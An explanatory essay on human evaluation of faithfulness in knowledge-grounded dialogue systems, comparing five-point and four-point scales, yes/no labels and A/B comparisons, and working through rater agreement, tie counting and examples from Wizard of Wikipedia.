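# Human ratings of faithfulness in knowledge-grounded dialogue: four-point scales, A/B comparisons and their limits

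## What raters are asked to judge

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system is a program that replies to a user with content taken from a text it receives along with the conversation. The text may be a sentence from an encyclopedia, a longer document or a list of facts from a database. The reply should suit the conversation and contain nothing that the text does not support. Systems built on language models often write fluent sentences with names, dates or events that appear nowhere in the text, or attach a fact to the wrong person. Researchers call such content hallucination, and they commonly measure it by asking people, called raters, to judge each reply in a sample.

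To make that judgment, a rater needs the conversation so far, the reply, and the grounding knowledge, meaning the passage, sentence or set of facts on which the reply should rest. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, define the system's task in the same terms: given a conversation history and a piece of evidence, it must produce a reply that is faithful to the evidence and natural as the next turn. They assume that the right evidence has already been found. Copying the evidence is not enough, because a user's question may call for an inference or different wording.

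### The Wizard of Wikipedia dataset

Most of the experiments take their conversations from one dataset, which Dinan, Roller and colleagues at Facebook AI Research described in *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018). They paired crowdworkers in text chats. One, the apprentice, played a curious learner, and the other, the wizard, played somebody well informed and could see Wikipedia passages hidden from the apprentice. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search program fetched the opening paragraphs of articles that matched the last two turns, plus the first ten sentences of the article on the chosen topic, about 61 sentences in all. The wizard clicked the sentence most relevant to their intended reply, or "no sentence used" (6.2% of turns), and then typed the reply. The researchers told wizards to work the sentence into a relevant and, if possible, fun reply rather than parrot it. The dataset has 22,311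 conversations with 201,999 turns, on 1,365 topics.

The data files keep the clicked sentence in a field named "checked_sentence", which ParlAI's *Wizard of Wikipedia* documentation lists as the gold knowledge. Later experimenters give that sentence to a system, have it reply in the wizard's place, and ask raters to check the reply against the sentence.

This is convenient, but it relies on each point in a conversation having a single relevant knowledge sentence, an assumption that Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022), at Amazon Alexa AI, called brittle. A wizard who had read several passages could use all of them, or their own memory, and the single click would not record that.

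Dinan and colleagues asked people to chat with a system for three to five turns and then rate, from 1 to 5, how much they liked the conversation. They did not ask about faithfulness, and liking is a poor measure of how much a system uses knowledge. On topics that also occurred in the training data, the system whose wording overlapped most with Wikipedia scored 2.92, while the best-liked system scored 3.43.

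### One passage and three replies

An example from Wilie, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *PICK*, contains most of the difficulties that raters face. One speaker likes Elvis Presley. The other names "Hound Dog" as a favourite, and the first answers that they love that song and also like Presley's version of "My Way". The grounding knowledge is a single sentence. According to it, Presley's music career "began there in 1954", when he recorded at Sun Records. His producer there was Sam Phillips, who hoped to find more listeners for African American music. There are three candidate replies:

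- **The album reply**, the normal output of GPT-2, an early language model: he started his career in 1954 and recorded his first album "in the early 60s".
- **The producer reply**, which the PICK method selected from several candidates by automatic scores: his career began in 1954, "he was a producer", and he hoped to find more listeners for African American music. The last part repeats the passage's wording about Phillips.
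- **The human reply**, which the wizard typed: Elvis started his career in 1954, recording at Sun Records with producer Sam Phillips.

### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Faithfulness is the degree to which the grounding knowledge supports everything that a reply asserts. The human reply is fully faithful because the date, the label and the producer all appear in the passage, though some other human replies in the dataset are not. Hallucination is content that the grounding knowledge does not support, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats the two terms as opposites. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) instead reserves "hallucination" for false or fabricated information, so a true statement missing from the document is unfaithful but not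 a hallucination. The wider sense is more useful here because it matches what raters can check.

Hallucinations come in two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the grounding knowledge or the conversation so far. An extrinsic hallucination is content that they neither support nor contradict. The album reply contains an extrinsic one, because the passage has nothing about albums. The producer reply contains an intrinsic one, because it gives Presley the job and the ambition that belong to Phillips in the passage.

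The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations is less clear than the definitions suggest, so raters can agree that a reply is unfaithful and still disagree about the kind. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) draws the boundary by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms from the source, while an extrinsic one brings in material from outside. The producer reply is plainly intrinsic on that test. If the test is contradiction, a strict reader could object that the source doesn't rule out Presley having been a producer too. Another rater might take the 1954 recordings for an album and so mark the album reply as a contradiction.

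Factuality is a separate matter of whether a reply is true of the world, whatever the grounding knowledge contains. Presley's first album came out in 1956, so the album reply is false as well as unsupported, but a rater can judge its faithfulness without knowing that. A reply can also be true but unsupported. In the same passage, the word "there" refers to Memphis, which the Wikipedia article names one sentence earlier. A reply that said Presley's career began in Memphis would be right, but a rater who saw only the clicked sentence would have to mark the claim as unsupported.

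How often unsupported content is true depends on the task and the system. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators examined summaries of 500 news articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The share of true ones was highest for pretrained models, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for later systems.

Researchers also differ on whether a harmless addition should count against a reply. Ji and colleagues note in their survey that tolerance is higher in dialogue than in summarization, because users want an engaging partner as well as a faithful one. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly allows additions in open-ended dialogue if they introduce no false facts, but counts knowledge-grounded dialogue among the tasks where faithfulness is expected. Rashkin and colleagues are stricter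 and bar personal remarks and invented traits altogether. Under their rule, a system could not answer the Elvis fan as a person might, with "I love that version too".

Three other qualities are easy to confuse with faithfulness.

*Fluency* is whether the language is grammatical and readable. The producer reply is a little clumsy, but nobody would fail to understand it.

*Relevance* is whether the reply suits the conversation. The human reply here is not especially relevant, because the apprentice has just mentioned "My Way" and the wizard turns to 1954. A rater who takes a point off for faithfulness because this seems abrupt is judging relevance instead.

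*Completeness* is how much of the grounding knowledge the reply conveys. The human reply leaves out what Phillips wanted. This is an omission, not a hallucination, though some rating instructions have raters count omissions against faithfulness. The producer reply covers that part of the passage but misstates it.

A reply such as "Great song!" has no factual content for a passage to support, so it is perfectly faithful on a literal reading of the definition. A system could therefore score well without giving any information. Faithfulness also depends on the conversation. Nandwani and colleagues define a reply *r* as faithful to a document *d* and a dialogue history *h* if and only if *d* and *h* together entail *r*, written *d*, *h* ⊨ *r*. Even in the Elvis example, the passage begins with "His" and the album reply with "He", and raters can tell who "he" is only from the conversation.

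### Why researchers ask people

Counting shared words is much cheaper than paying raters. A common measure, Knowledge F1, compares the words of a reply with those of the grounding knowledge. Precision is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the passage. Recall is the share of the passage's words that also occur in the reply. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in reply + words in passage)

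Without "a", "an" and "the", the Sun Records passage has 27 words. The three replies then score as follows.

| Reply | Words | Shared with passage | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Album | 14 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Producer | 22 | 18 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Human | 15 | 13 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The producer reply ranks first because it reuses most of the passage, while the human reply scores lower because of what it omits. Precision alone would put the human reply slightly ahead. More generally, Rashkin and colleagues point out that a reply that drops the word "not" can keep a high precision even though its meaning changes completely. Wilie and colleagues used Knowledge F1 as one of PICK's two scores for choosing among candidates, which helps to explain why the method preferred the producer reply. In their table caption, they describe the replies that PICK selected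 as more faithful than the model's normal output.

Nandwani and colleagues tested automatic measures on BEGIN, a collection of 11,059 system replies with human labels, of which 23.3% were labelled "fully attributable". Word-overlap F1, with a cut-off tuned on separate data, found 78.5% of the faithful replies in the test portion, but only 40.1% of the replies it marked as faithful were. The group's own measure, which compares a reply's probability under a language model with and without the document, raised the second figure to 60.7%. Because the human labels were the standard in this test, any errors in them also affect the measures' scores.

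### Three ways to put the question

The survey by Ji and colleagues divides human evaluation of hallucination into scoring and comparing. Scoring can use several grades or a yes or no, so three forms are common.

The graded form is usually called a **Likert scale**. Strictly, a Likert scale measures agreement with statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but in this literature the name covers any short ordered scale, such as 1 to 4. The wording that tells a rater what a point means is its **anchor**. Suppose 1 means that the passage supports none of the claims in the reply, 2 means some of them, 3 means most and 4 means all. The human reply gets a 4. The album reply makes two claims and one has support, so a 2 seems right, though a lenient rater may give a 3. The producer reply makes three claims and only the date has support, which again means a 2, but a rater who reads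 quickly and recognises words from the passage may well give it a 3. A reply that invents a date and a reply that swaps two people can therefore get the same score.

In an **A/B comparison**, the rater sees two replies to the same conversation and says which is better, either overall or in one named aspect. The choice of aspect can change the result. *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations* (2024) had raters compare original replies with corrected versions, using 100 examples from each of three datasets, and judge fluency, faithfulness to the source and paraphrasing separately. A careful rater asked about faithfulness prefers the human reply to either machine reply. Choosing between the album reply and the producer reply is harder. One rater may count the false claims and pick the album reply, while another may feel that the producer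 reply is closer to the passage. Without a tie option, the rater must pick one, and the recorded result won't show that both were unfaithful. *RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also let raters answer "neither" or "both", though its comparison was about fluency.

To judge faithfulness, raters in the RHO study labelled each reply as faithful or hallucinated, then classified the hallucinations as intrinsic, extrinsic or both. The first label clearly separates the human reply from the two machine replies, and the second can distinguish the two types of hallucination. Neither records how much of a reply is wrong, so a long reply with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

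| Reply | Four-point scale | A/B comparison on faithfulness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Album | 2, perhaps 3 | Loses to human; uncertain against producer | Hallucinated (extrinsic) |
| Producer | 2, or 3 from a hasty rater | Loses to human; uncertain against album | Hallucinated (intrinsic) |
| Human | 4 | Beats both | Faithful |

### Measuring agreement

Since raters differ, researchers usually collect several judgments per reply and report how well they agree. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. **Krippendorff's alpha** corrects for this by comparing the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

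alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two raters label ten replies as supported or unsupported. Each finds one unsupported reply, but not the same one, so they agree on eight of the ten replies, or 80%. Of their 20 labels, 18 are "supported", so two labels drawn at random would differ about 19% of the time. The raters differed 20% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.200/0.189, or about −0.06, which means these labels give no evidence that the raters can identify the same hallucinations.

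Now suppose that the raters again agree on eight, but mark four of those as supported and four as unsupported, and each rater marks a different one of the remaining two as unsupported. Half of all the ratings are then "unsupported", chance disagreement rises to about 53%, and alpha is about 0.62. Alpha measures only consistency, so even a high value doesn't show that the ratings are correct. If two raters both overlook that the producer reply gives Phillips's job to Presley, they still agree perfectly about that reply.

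For graded scales, alpha can also weight disagreements by their size. If the differences are squared, a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 3 and 4.

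## A five-point question about support: Google's 2021 study

The study by Rashkin and colleagues at Google Research is an early, simple example of the graded form. They wanted to make systems more faithful and relied mainly on human ratings to show that their method worked.

They further trained the language model T5 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Of the training replies, 44% use the first person and only 23% are entailed by the chosen sentence, according to an automatic classifier. A model that imitates such replies will also make small talk and invent information, so the group measured whether each training reply avoided words such as "I", what share of its words occurred in the evidence, and whether the classifier predicted entailment. They added the results to the start of the model's input as short labels called control codes. When the trained model wrote new replies, they always set the codes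 to no first person, high word overlap and entailed. They also tried resampling, where the model writes up to ten replies until one passes the same three checks.

### The questions and the results

The raters graded six systems. Four were versions of T5: plain, with control codes, with resampling, and with both. The others were the baseline that Dinan and colleagues built for the dataset, presented at a conference in 2019, and dodecaDialogue, a 2020 system trained on many dialogue tasks at once. The group drew 100 replies per system from the part of the test set whose topics also occur in the training data. Three raters graded each reply on four questions:

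- Fluency: "Is this response fluent and grammatical?"
- Relevance: "Is this response a natural reply to the previous utterance in the conversation?"
- Faithfulness: "Are all parts of the response supported by the document?"
- Objectivity: "Does the response contain only objective/factual information?"

A note beside the faithfulness question told raters to disregard fluency and relevance. Every answer was a number from 1 ("no not at all") to 5 ("yes, very much"), and points 2, 3 and 4 had no labels.

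| System | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline | 4.61 | 2.48 | 2.26 |
| Plain T5 | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| T5 with resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| dodecaDialogue | 4.73 | 4.37 | 3.92 |
| T5 with both methods | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |
| T5 with control codes | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |

Fluency is missing from the table because every system averaged 4.99 or 5.00.

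Control codes raised T5's faithfulness by almost a full point. The group used Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of grades to have different spreads, to compare each average with the best one in its column. All five other systems scored significantly lower on faithfulness than T5 with control codes, though the differences for dodecaDialogue and T5 with both methods were significant only at the 0.05 level. The test treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5. It also assumes that observations are independent, but three grades for the same reply are not. A test on 300 grades per system would therefore overstate the evidence compared with one on 100 reply averages.

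The separate objectivity question was meant to catch personal remarks. A reply can be objective in tone but partly unsupported, like the album reply in the Elvis example. But a personal remark should normally fail both questions, because an encyclopedia sentence cannot support "I love bagels". If raters had applied the word "all" strictly, faithfulness should therefore have scored no higher than objectivity in most cases. Instead, it scored higher for all six systems, by 0.84 for plain T5. Most likely, raters gave partial credit for support when a reply mixed a personal remark with a fact from the document, but penalized the same remark more heavily under objectivity.

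### A yes/no question answered in degrees

Whether all parts of a reply have support is a yes-or-no question. "Yes" should therefore be a 5, which leaves four numbers for "no" and no guidance for choosing among them. Three raters could all give a 3 for different reasons. One might estimate how much of the reply has support, another might consider how serious the error is, and a third might use the middle of the scale when unsure.

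Survey researchers call this problem a mismatch between a question and its answer options. Smyth and Olson (2018), in *The Effects of Mismatches Between Survey Question Stems and Response Options*, made 22 experimental comparisons in a postal and a telephone survey. Some of their questions had yes/no wording but ordered options, such as "Are you concerned about threats to personal privacy?" with four levels of concern. Mismatched questions generally produced poorer data, as measured by skipped questions and response times, and the answers often differed. In the privacy example, "no" fits one option and "yes" could mean any of the other three, while in the Google question "no" is the answer that could mean several options. The comparison is limited because raters who grade hundreds of replies can settle on a shared convention, and survey respondents can't.

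Rashkin and colleagues said they used five points to allow raters more flexibility. A second study can help check what that flexibility achieved. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), written by a larger group that included all four members of the first, evaluated four of the same systems with a yes/no question about full support. Five annotators judged each of 200 replies per system, and the majority decided. The table shows these results beside the five-point averages and the share of replies that the first study's classifier predicted to be entailed.

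| System | Average grade, 1 to 5 | "Yes, fully supported" | Predicted entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline | 2.48 | 19.8% | 29.3% |
| Plain T5 | 3.66 | 39.8% | 45.1% |
| dodecaDialogue | 4.37 | 60.1% | 70.3% |
| T5 with both methods | 4.42 | 92.4% | 94.0% |

The systems rank in the same order on both questions, but the gaps between them are very different. dodecaDialogue is 0.05 behind the controlled T5 on the five-point scale, which looks like a tie, but 32 percentage points behind on the yes/no question.

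Partly supported replies probably account for much of this. The yes/no instructions were strict. Under them, if a document says the New York subway opened in 1904, a reply that says "late 1904" is not fully supported. Many people would give that reply a 4 on a five-point scale. If the 40% of dodecaDialogue's replies that failed the yes/no question averaged about 3.4 and the rest got a 5, the system would average 4.37.

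The same calculation does not match the ratings for the controlled T5. If 92.4% of its replies scored 5 and the rest scored 1, its average would be 4.70, but the raters gave it 4.42. The difference in samples may fully explain the gap, since the second study used only replies to turns containing a question mark and left out replies that annotators flagged or could not interpret. Or the first raters may have given 3s and 4s to fully supported replies. The scale's middle points had no wording, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

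The flexibility was real, but its benefit is hard to see. The larger group acknowledged that some uses may need finer measures, but chose yes/no because it made the task much simpler for annotators. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), which rewrote Wizard of Wikipedia replies to remove hallucinations, also cited flexibility as a reason for using scales of 1 to 4. It used those scales for qualities such as cooperativeness and engagingness, but had raters put faithfulness into categories.

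### The cost in relevance

Control codes lowered T5's relevance from 4.84 to 4.66, a significant difference that Rashkin and colleagues called slight. The 2019 baseline scored even lower, at 4.61, but did not differ significantly from the best system, presumably because its grades varied more. Adding resampling raised relevance back to 4.82 but lowered faithfulness by 0.22.

The group also trained GPT-2 in the same way, and one of its replies shows the problem. A user says they have no sense of balance and find even a bicycle hard. The controlled system replies that people have also used unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking. The document supports this, but it is an odd reply to that user.

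The loss of quality was much larger in the *FaithDial* study, where control codes reduced T5's hallucinated replies from 55.8% to 44.2% but cooperativeness fell from 2.97 to 1.97 on the four-point scale. That drop is a third of the scale's range, while the drop in relevance in the Google study was less than a twentieth of its scale's range. The two figures are not directly comparable, because cooperativeness is a broader quality than being a natural reply, and raters scored it only for replies they had found faithful. But in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), linguists also classed 42% of replies from a GPT-2 version as supported but uncooperative, and many of these were copied from the evidence. The Google study's drop of 0.18 probably understates what users would notice.

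### Why the raters agreed so well

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 for fluency, 0.91 for relevance, 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.96 for objectivity. These values are very high, since crowd workers often agree much less on short scales whose middle points have no labels.

The wide spacing of the systems is one possible cause of the high alpha. Including one very bad system raises the disagreement expected by chance, which makes the raters seem to agree more. The effect here is probably modest. The six faithfulness averages have a variance of about 0.53. If the individual grades had a variance of 2 and alpha used squared differences, removing the differences between systems would lower alpha only from 0.88 to about 0.84.

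The differences among replies within each system probably mattered more. About half of plain T5's replies contain the first person, and many others stay close to the evidence. Raters can easily tell a near-copy of the evidence from an invented anecdote. For objectivity, a rater could do well by looking for the word "I", which would explain why that question had the highest alpha. Because alpha was computed with squared differences, a disagreement between 4 and 5 would also hardly lower it.

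Ashwin Kakarla and his team, thanked in the paper for help with the annotations, are also thanked in the later attribution study. Rashkin and colleagues describe that study's annotators as nine full-time employees in Hyderabad, trained for the task. They wrote justifications for their first judgments and received corrections from the researchers. If the first study used similar people, the raters' agreement partly reflects shared training.

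Training alone was not enough to ensure high agreement. Kakarla's team also helped label BEGIN, the collection on which Nandwani and colleagues tested automatic measures. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) reports an alpha of 0.7 for those labels, which sorted replies from three datasets into three categories, after the annotators had completed two rounds of practice. On another dataset in the attribution study, alpha for support was 0.76 among the annotators but only 0.54 between them and two of the researchers, who tended to be stricter.

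The alpha of 0.80 for fluency is the strangest of the four, because the fluency averages were 4.99 and 5.00. Nearly uniform grades tend to bring alpha down towards zero, as in the earlier example of two raters who labelled almost every reply as supported. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* reports a real case, in which alpha for language and clarity was 0.02 while another agreement coefficient was 0.88.

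An alpha of 0.80 is possible if the raters agreed about a few bad replies. Suppose that all three raters gave a 4 to one reply from each of the two systems that averaged 4.99, that one rater gave a stray 4 to some other reply, and that the remaining 1,793 grades were 5. This reproduces the published averages, and alpha is about 0.86. A second stray 4 lowers it to about 0.75. If the seven 4s in the first case had gone to seven different replies, alpha would have been about zero. The figure of 0.80 may well be right, but it would depend on two or three replies out of 600, and it is almost no evidence of how well these raters judge fluency in general.

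### Checking the grades against word overlap

Rashkin and colleagues also compared the raters' grades with the automatic measures for each reply. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means no such relation.

| Automatic measure | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reply's words found in the evidence | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Share of the evidence's words found in the reply | 0.67 | 0.38 |
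| Predicted entailment | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| No first person | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Correlations with fluency and relevance were all between −0.04 and 0.05. For fluency that was inevitable, since the grades barely varied.

The group concluded that the measures can appropriately estimate how people perceive groundedness, which seems fair for this mixture of replies. The result also suggests that the raters judged support separately from relevance, as their instructions required.

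The correlations are weaker evidence that the method worked. Three of the six systems had been steered towards these measures, so the group expected them to have an advantage on automatic scores and relied more on human ratings. A correlation of 0.83 over a pool of near-copies and personal chat does not show that the measure can rank two good systems. On the part of the test set with familiar topics, from which the graded replies came, T5 with both methods beat T5 with control codes alone on word overlap (85.0% against 84.3%) and predicted entailment (94.0% against 89.0%), yet raters found it less faithful.

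A high correlation could mean that word overlap is a good sign of support, or that hurried raters treat it as one, and the figures can't distinguish the two. The difference matters when a system is tuned to an overlap measure, because the tuning can reward unsupported replies that copy heavily. Dziri and colleagues sorted the replies in BEGIN by how much they copied. Unsupported replies that copied long stretches scored higher on average than supported paraphrases on every overlap and similarity measure they tested.

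### The George Foreman grill

One conversation in the paper contains such a reply. A user who is thinking of buying a George Foreman grill learns that the boxer promotes it and asks whether Foreman also invented it. According to the evidence, Michael Boehm of Batavia, Illinois, created the concept, but dodecaDialogue replied "yes, the concept was created by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". GPT-2 made the same mistake with and without control codes. These replies come from the development set, so they were not among the 600 that the raters graded.

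The reply has ten words, not counting "the", and nine of them occur in the evidence, so its precision is 0.90. The answer that Rashkin and colleagues would have preferred, "No, it was Michael Boehm", has a precision of 0.60.

A rater has to give one score for all of this. The name, town and state are correct, so a rater who goes by the amount of supported content would give a 4. One who treats "yes" as just a conversational opening could give a 5. But "yes" answers the user's question, and it means that Foreman invented the grill, which the evidence contradicts. A rater who sees this as the main claim would give a 1 or a 2. The other three questions don't help much, because the sentence is fluent, on topic and free of personal opinion. The reply fails under the later yes/no instructions, because annotators had to work out what it meant in the conversation and then check whether the document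 supported all of it.

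## A four-point scale for faithfulness beside A/B comparisons for fluency and relevance

*Diverse and Faithful Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Sequential Posterior Inference* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) used a four-point scale for faithfulness and A/B comparisons for fluency and relevance, whereas Google's raters graded every quality on the same five-point scale.

Their system, SPI (Sequential Posterior Inference), picks one of roughly 60 candidate sentences and writes a reply from it. The researchers trained both steps together so that SPI would learn to pick sentences from which it could reproduce the human reply. They compared it with KnowledGPT, a 2020 system that ranks the candidates and gives the language model GPT-2 as many as will fit.

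### The set-up and the scores

The researchers randomly drew 50 samples from each of the two Wizard of Wikipedia test sets, one with topics that occur in the training data and one with new topics. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each sample. Workers had to have Amazon's "masters" status, at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%, and be in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom or the United States. For each comparison, workers saw one context and a reply from each system.

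A fluent reply was complete, grammatical and consistent with itself, without repetition. Relevance was whether both the reply and the sentence the system had selected suited the conversation so far. A faithful reply was fully supported by the external knowledge and the conversation, and conveyed the knowledge correctly. Raters scored faithfulness from 4 down to 1.

| Quality | KnowledGPT, familiar topics | SPI, familiar topics | KnowledGPT, new topics | SPI, new topics |
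|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (A/B) | 62.5% | 88.7% | 60.3% | 83.3% |
| Relevance (A/B) | 70.8% | 79.8% | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Faithfulness (1 to 4) | 3.33 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 3.65 |

SPI's average faithfulness rating was higher by 0.33 on familiar topics and 0.23 on new ones, and its advantage was significant in a pairwise t-test (p < 0.05). Xu and colleagues describe the replies of both systems as only partially faithful, though the averages don't show how many replies fell short.

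They report no measure of agreement among the raters for any of the three questions, and the average rating of 3.33 doesn't show how closely the raters agreed. This matters because agreement on faithfulness can depend heavily on the instructions. For *MEMERAG* (2025), a benchmark of answers based on retrieved text, three annotators tried out a set of faithfulness labels on ten answers and agreed poorly. A second round with fewer labels reached only 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient that is 1 when agreement is perfect. After the researchers studied the disagreements and rewrote the guidelines, it reached 0.81.

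A small sample does not justify omitting agreement. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) also used 50 items, which two experts graded from 0 to 1 against the supplied passages. It reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.85 among the two experts and an automatic judge.

Amazon's entry requirements cover a worker's past record, so they don't measure how carefully the worker read these replies. *Retrieval-Free Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Response Generation with Adapters* (2021), an earlier paper with the same first author, set almost the same requirements but also checked how long workers spent on the task. Comparisons of how informative two replies were took 168 seconds on average, and the researchers rejected workers who spent less than 10 seconds.

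### Recovering the ties

In the A/B comparisons, Xu and colleagues gave a system a point whenever its reply was equally good or better, so both systems got a point for a tie. That is why the two fluency scores for familiar topics add up to 151.2%. SPI's 88.7% therefore includes ties, and it doesn't mean that raters preferred SPI's reply in almost nine cases out of ten.

If every judgment was a win, a loss or a tie, simple arithmetic recovers all three. Let *K* be the percentage of judgments that favoured KnowledGPT, *S* the percentage that favoured SPI and *T* the percentage of ties. For fluency on familiar topics:

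*K* + *T* = 62.5

*S* + *T* = 88.7

*K* + *S* + *T* = 100

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives *T* = 62.5 + 88.7 − 100 = 51.2. KnowledGPT therefore won 11.3% of the judgments outright and SPI won 37.5%. The same steps work for the other three comparisons.

| Comparison | KnowledGPT better | Tie | SPI better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, familiar topics | 11.3% | 51.2% | 37.5% |
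| Fluency, new topics | 16.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Relevance, familiar topics | 20.2% | 50.6% | 29.2% |
| Relevance, new topics | 25.6% | 36.6% | 37.8% |

SPI's lead in percentage points is the same as in the published scores (26.2 in the first row), but those scores make KnowledGPT look stronger because more than four-fifths of its 62.5% comes from ties. Dropping the ties would have given 76.8% against 23.2%, and giving each side half a point for a tie would have given 63.1% against 36.9%.

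The lead in relevance is much less secure than the lead in fluency. If each percentage is based on 150 judgments, three for each of 50 samples, raters preferred SPI's relevance 44 times and KnowledGPT's 30 times on familiar topics. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. For the 57 to 38 split on new topics, the figure is about 6%. The fluency split on familiar topics, 56 to 17, would almost never happen by chance. These calculations overstate how secure the leads are, because they treat three judgments of the same pair of replies as independent.

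Counting ties differently would not fix this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models, and handled ties in three ways: leaving them out, counting them as half a vote for each model, and counting them as votes against one of the models. With all three methods, finding the better of two nearly even models would still take thousands of judgments.

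### Where the arithmetic is uncertain

Only two of the eight published A/B scores, 88.7% and 83.3%, are possible with 150 judgments. A score of 62.5%, for example, is impossible because 93 out of 150 is 62.0% and 94 is 62.7%. Xu and colleagues describe each score as a share of the data samples, but with 50 samples every score would be an even whole number, and none of the eight is.

Some judgments may have been missing, but no single total up to 150 gives both 62.5% and 88.7% after ordinary rounding, so the two systems' scores may not come from the same set of judgments. The tie counts above are therefore approximate.

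It is also unclear whether raters had only three possible answers. *Retrieval-Free Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Response Generation with Adapters* gave raters four: the first reply, the second, both or neither. Ji and colleagues offered the same choices for fluency in the RHO study, which shares two authors with the SPI paper. They reported wins, losses and ties in separate columns, which is much clearer. Against one baseline, for example, RHO won 17.00% of the comparisons, lost 12.67% and tied 70.33%. Under the SPI scoring rule, the same result would appear as 87.33% against 83.00%. Because the RHO columns add up to 100%, "neither" was probably counted as a tie.

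If the SPI raters could also answer "neither", the effect depends on how the researchers counted that answer. If they counted it as a tie, the arithmetic would not change, but the ties would include pairs of bad replies as well as pairs of good ones. If they gave no credit to either system, both would have fewer outright wins and there would be more ties. For example, if 5% of the fluency answers on familiar topics were "neither", KnowledGPT would have won 6.3% and SPI 32.5%, with 56.2% true ties. SPI would still lead by 26.2 percentage points.

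"Neither" can be a common choice when people have the option. In the votes on language models that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined, 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". People therefore judged both answers bad in nearly half of the votes without a winner.

A tie between two good replies is weak evidence that the systems are equally good, because some questions are too easy to reveal a difference. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws were more likely on very easy questions (risk ratio 1.37) and on highly objective ones (1.35). If a user asks for a simple fact, two systems of unequal ability may both produce a fluent sentence.

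### Why grade one quality and compare the others?

Xu and colleagues don't explain why they used a scale for faithfulness but comparisons for fluency and relevance. A good reason would be that faithfulness has a fixed standard, the source. Once the source supports every claim in a reply, the reply can't become more faithful, so a rater can judge it without seeing another reply, and the average score shows how far a system is from the maximum. Raters can't check fluency against a source, so to grade it they have to rely on their own idea of good writing. A second reply at least gives them something to compare the first with.

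There may be a more practical reason. Nearly every fluency grade in the Google ratings was a 5, so the grades could not separate the systems. In the SPI evaluation, raters preferred one reply in about half of the fluency comparisons. Seeing the replies side by side may have drawn attention to small differences, but the SPI definition of fluency also covered completeness and repetition, while the Google question mentioned only fluency and grammar.

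A/B comparisons don't measure absolute quality. SPI's fluency score shows that its replies usually read at least as well as KnowledGPT's, but both could still read badly. This limitation would matter more for faithfulness, because a system could win most comparisons and still regularly invent facts. Some researchers do compare replies on faithfulness, however.

Relevance fits the explanation less well. A rater can check a reply against the conversation, which is as fixed as the source, but no clear point exists at which a reply is as relevant as it can be. Other researchers have divided the qualities differently:

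- Nandwani and colleagues used one scale of agree, neutral and disagree for faithfulness, relevance and grammar.
- *Retrieval-Free Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Response Generation with Adapters* put correctness into an A/B comparison. Raters chose the more knowledgeable reply, taking into account both how much new information it added and whether it was correct.
- For *Multi-Stage Prompting for Knowledgeable Dialogue Generation* (2022), raters graded the relevance and correctness of the knowledge from 1 to 4, but compared finished replies on relevance, with ties allowed.

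The fixed standard is a sensible reason for the SPI design, but researchers in this field have not treated it as a rule. This reasoning also assumes that everyone knows which source a rater should use.

### "Little Red Corvette"

That assumption fails in one of the test conversations that Xu and colleagues reproduce. A user asks about the Chevrolet Corvette, and the system describes it as an iconic American sports car. The user then asks, "Do you remember the prince song Little Red Corvette?"

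KnowledGPT missed the change of subject. It selected a sentence about the first Corvette, a convertible that General Motors showed at its 1953 Motorama, and answered yes, adding that "it was first introduced" there as a concept car. SPI selected a sentence identifying "Little Red Corvette" as a song by Prince and replied, "I do. It was a song by American musician Prince."

Whether KnowledgGPT's reply is faithful depends on which source sentence it is checked against. The selected sentence supports almost all of the reply, so a rater who had only that sentence might give it a 4, but the sentence about the song supports none of it, which would mean a 1. After that question, the word "it" in the reply ought to mean the song, and the reply then claims that somebody introduced a Prince song at a car show in 1953, which neither sentence supports.

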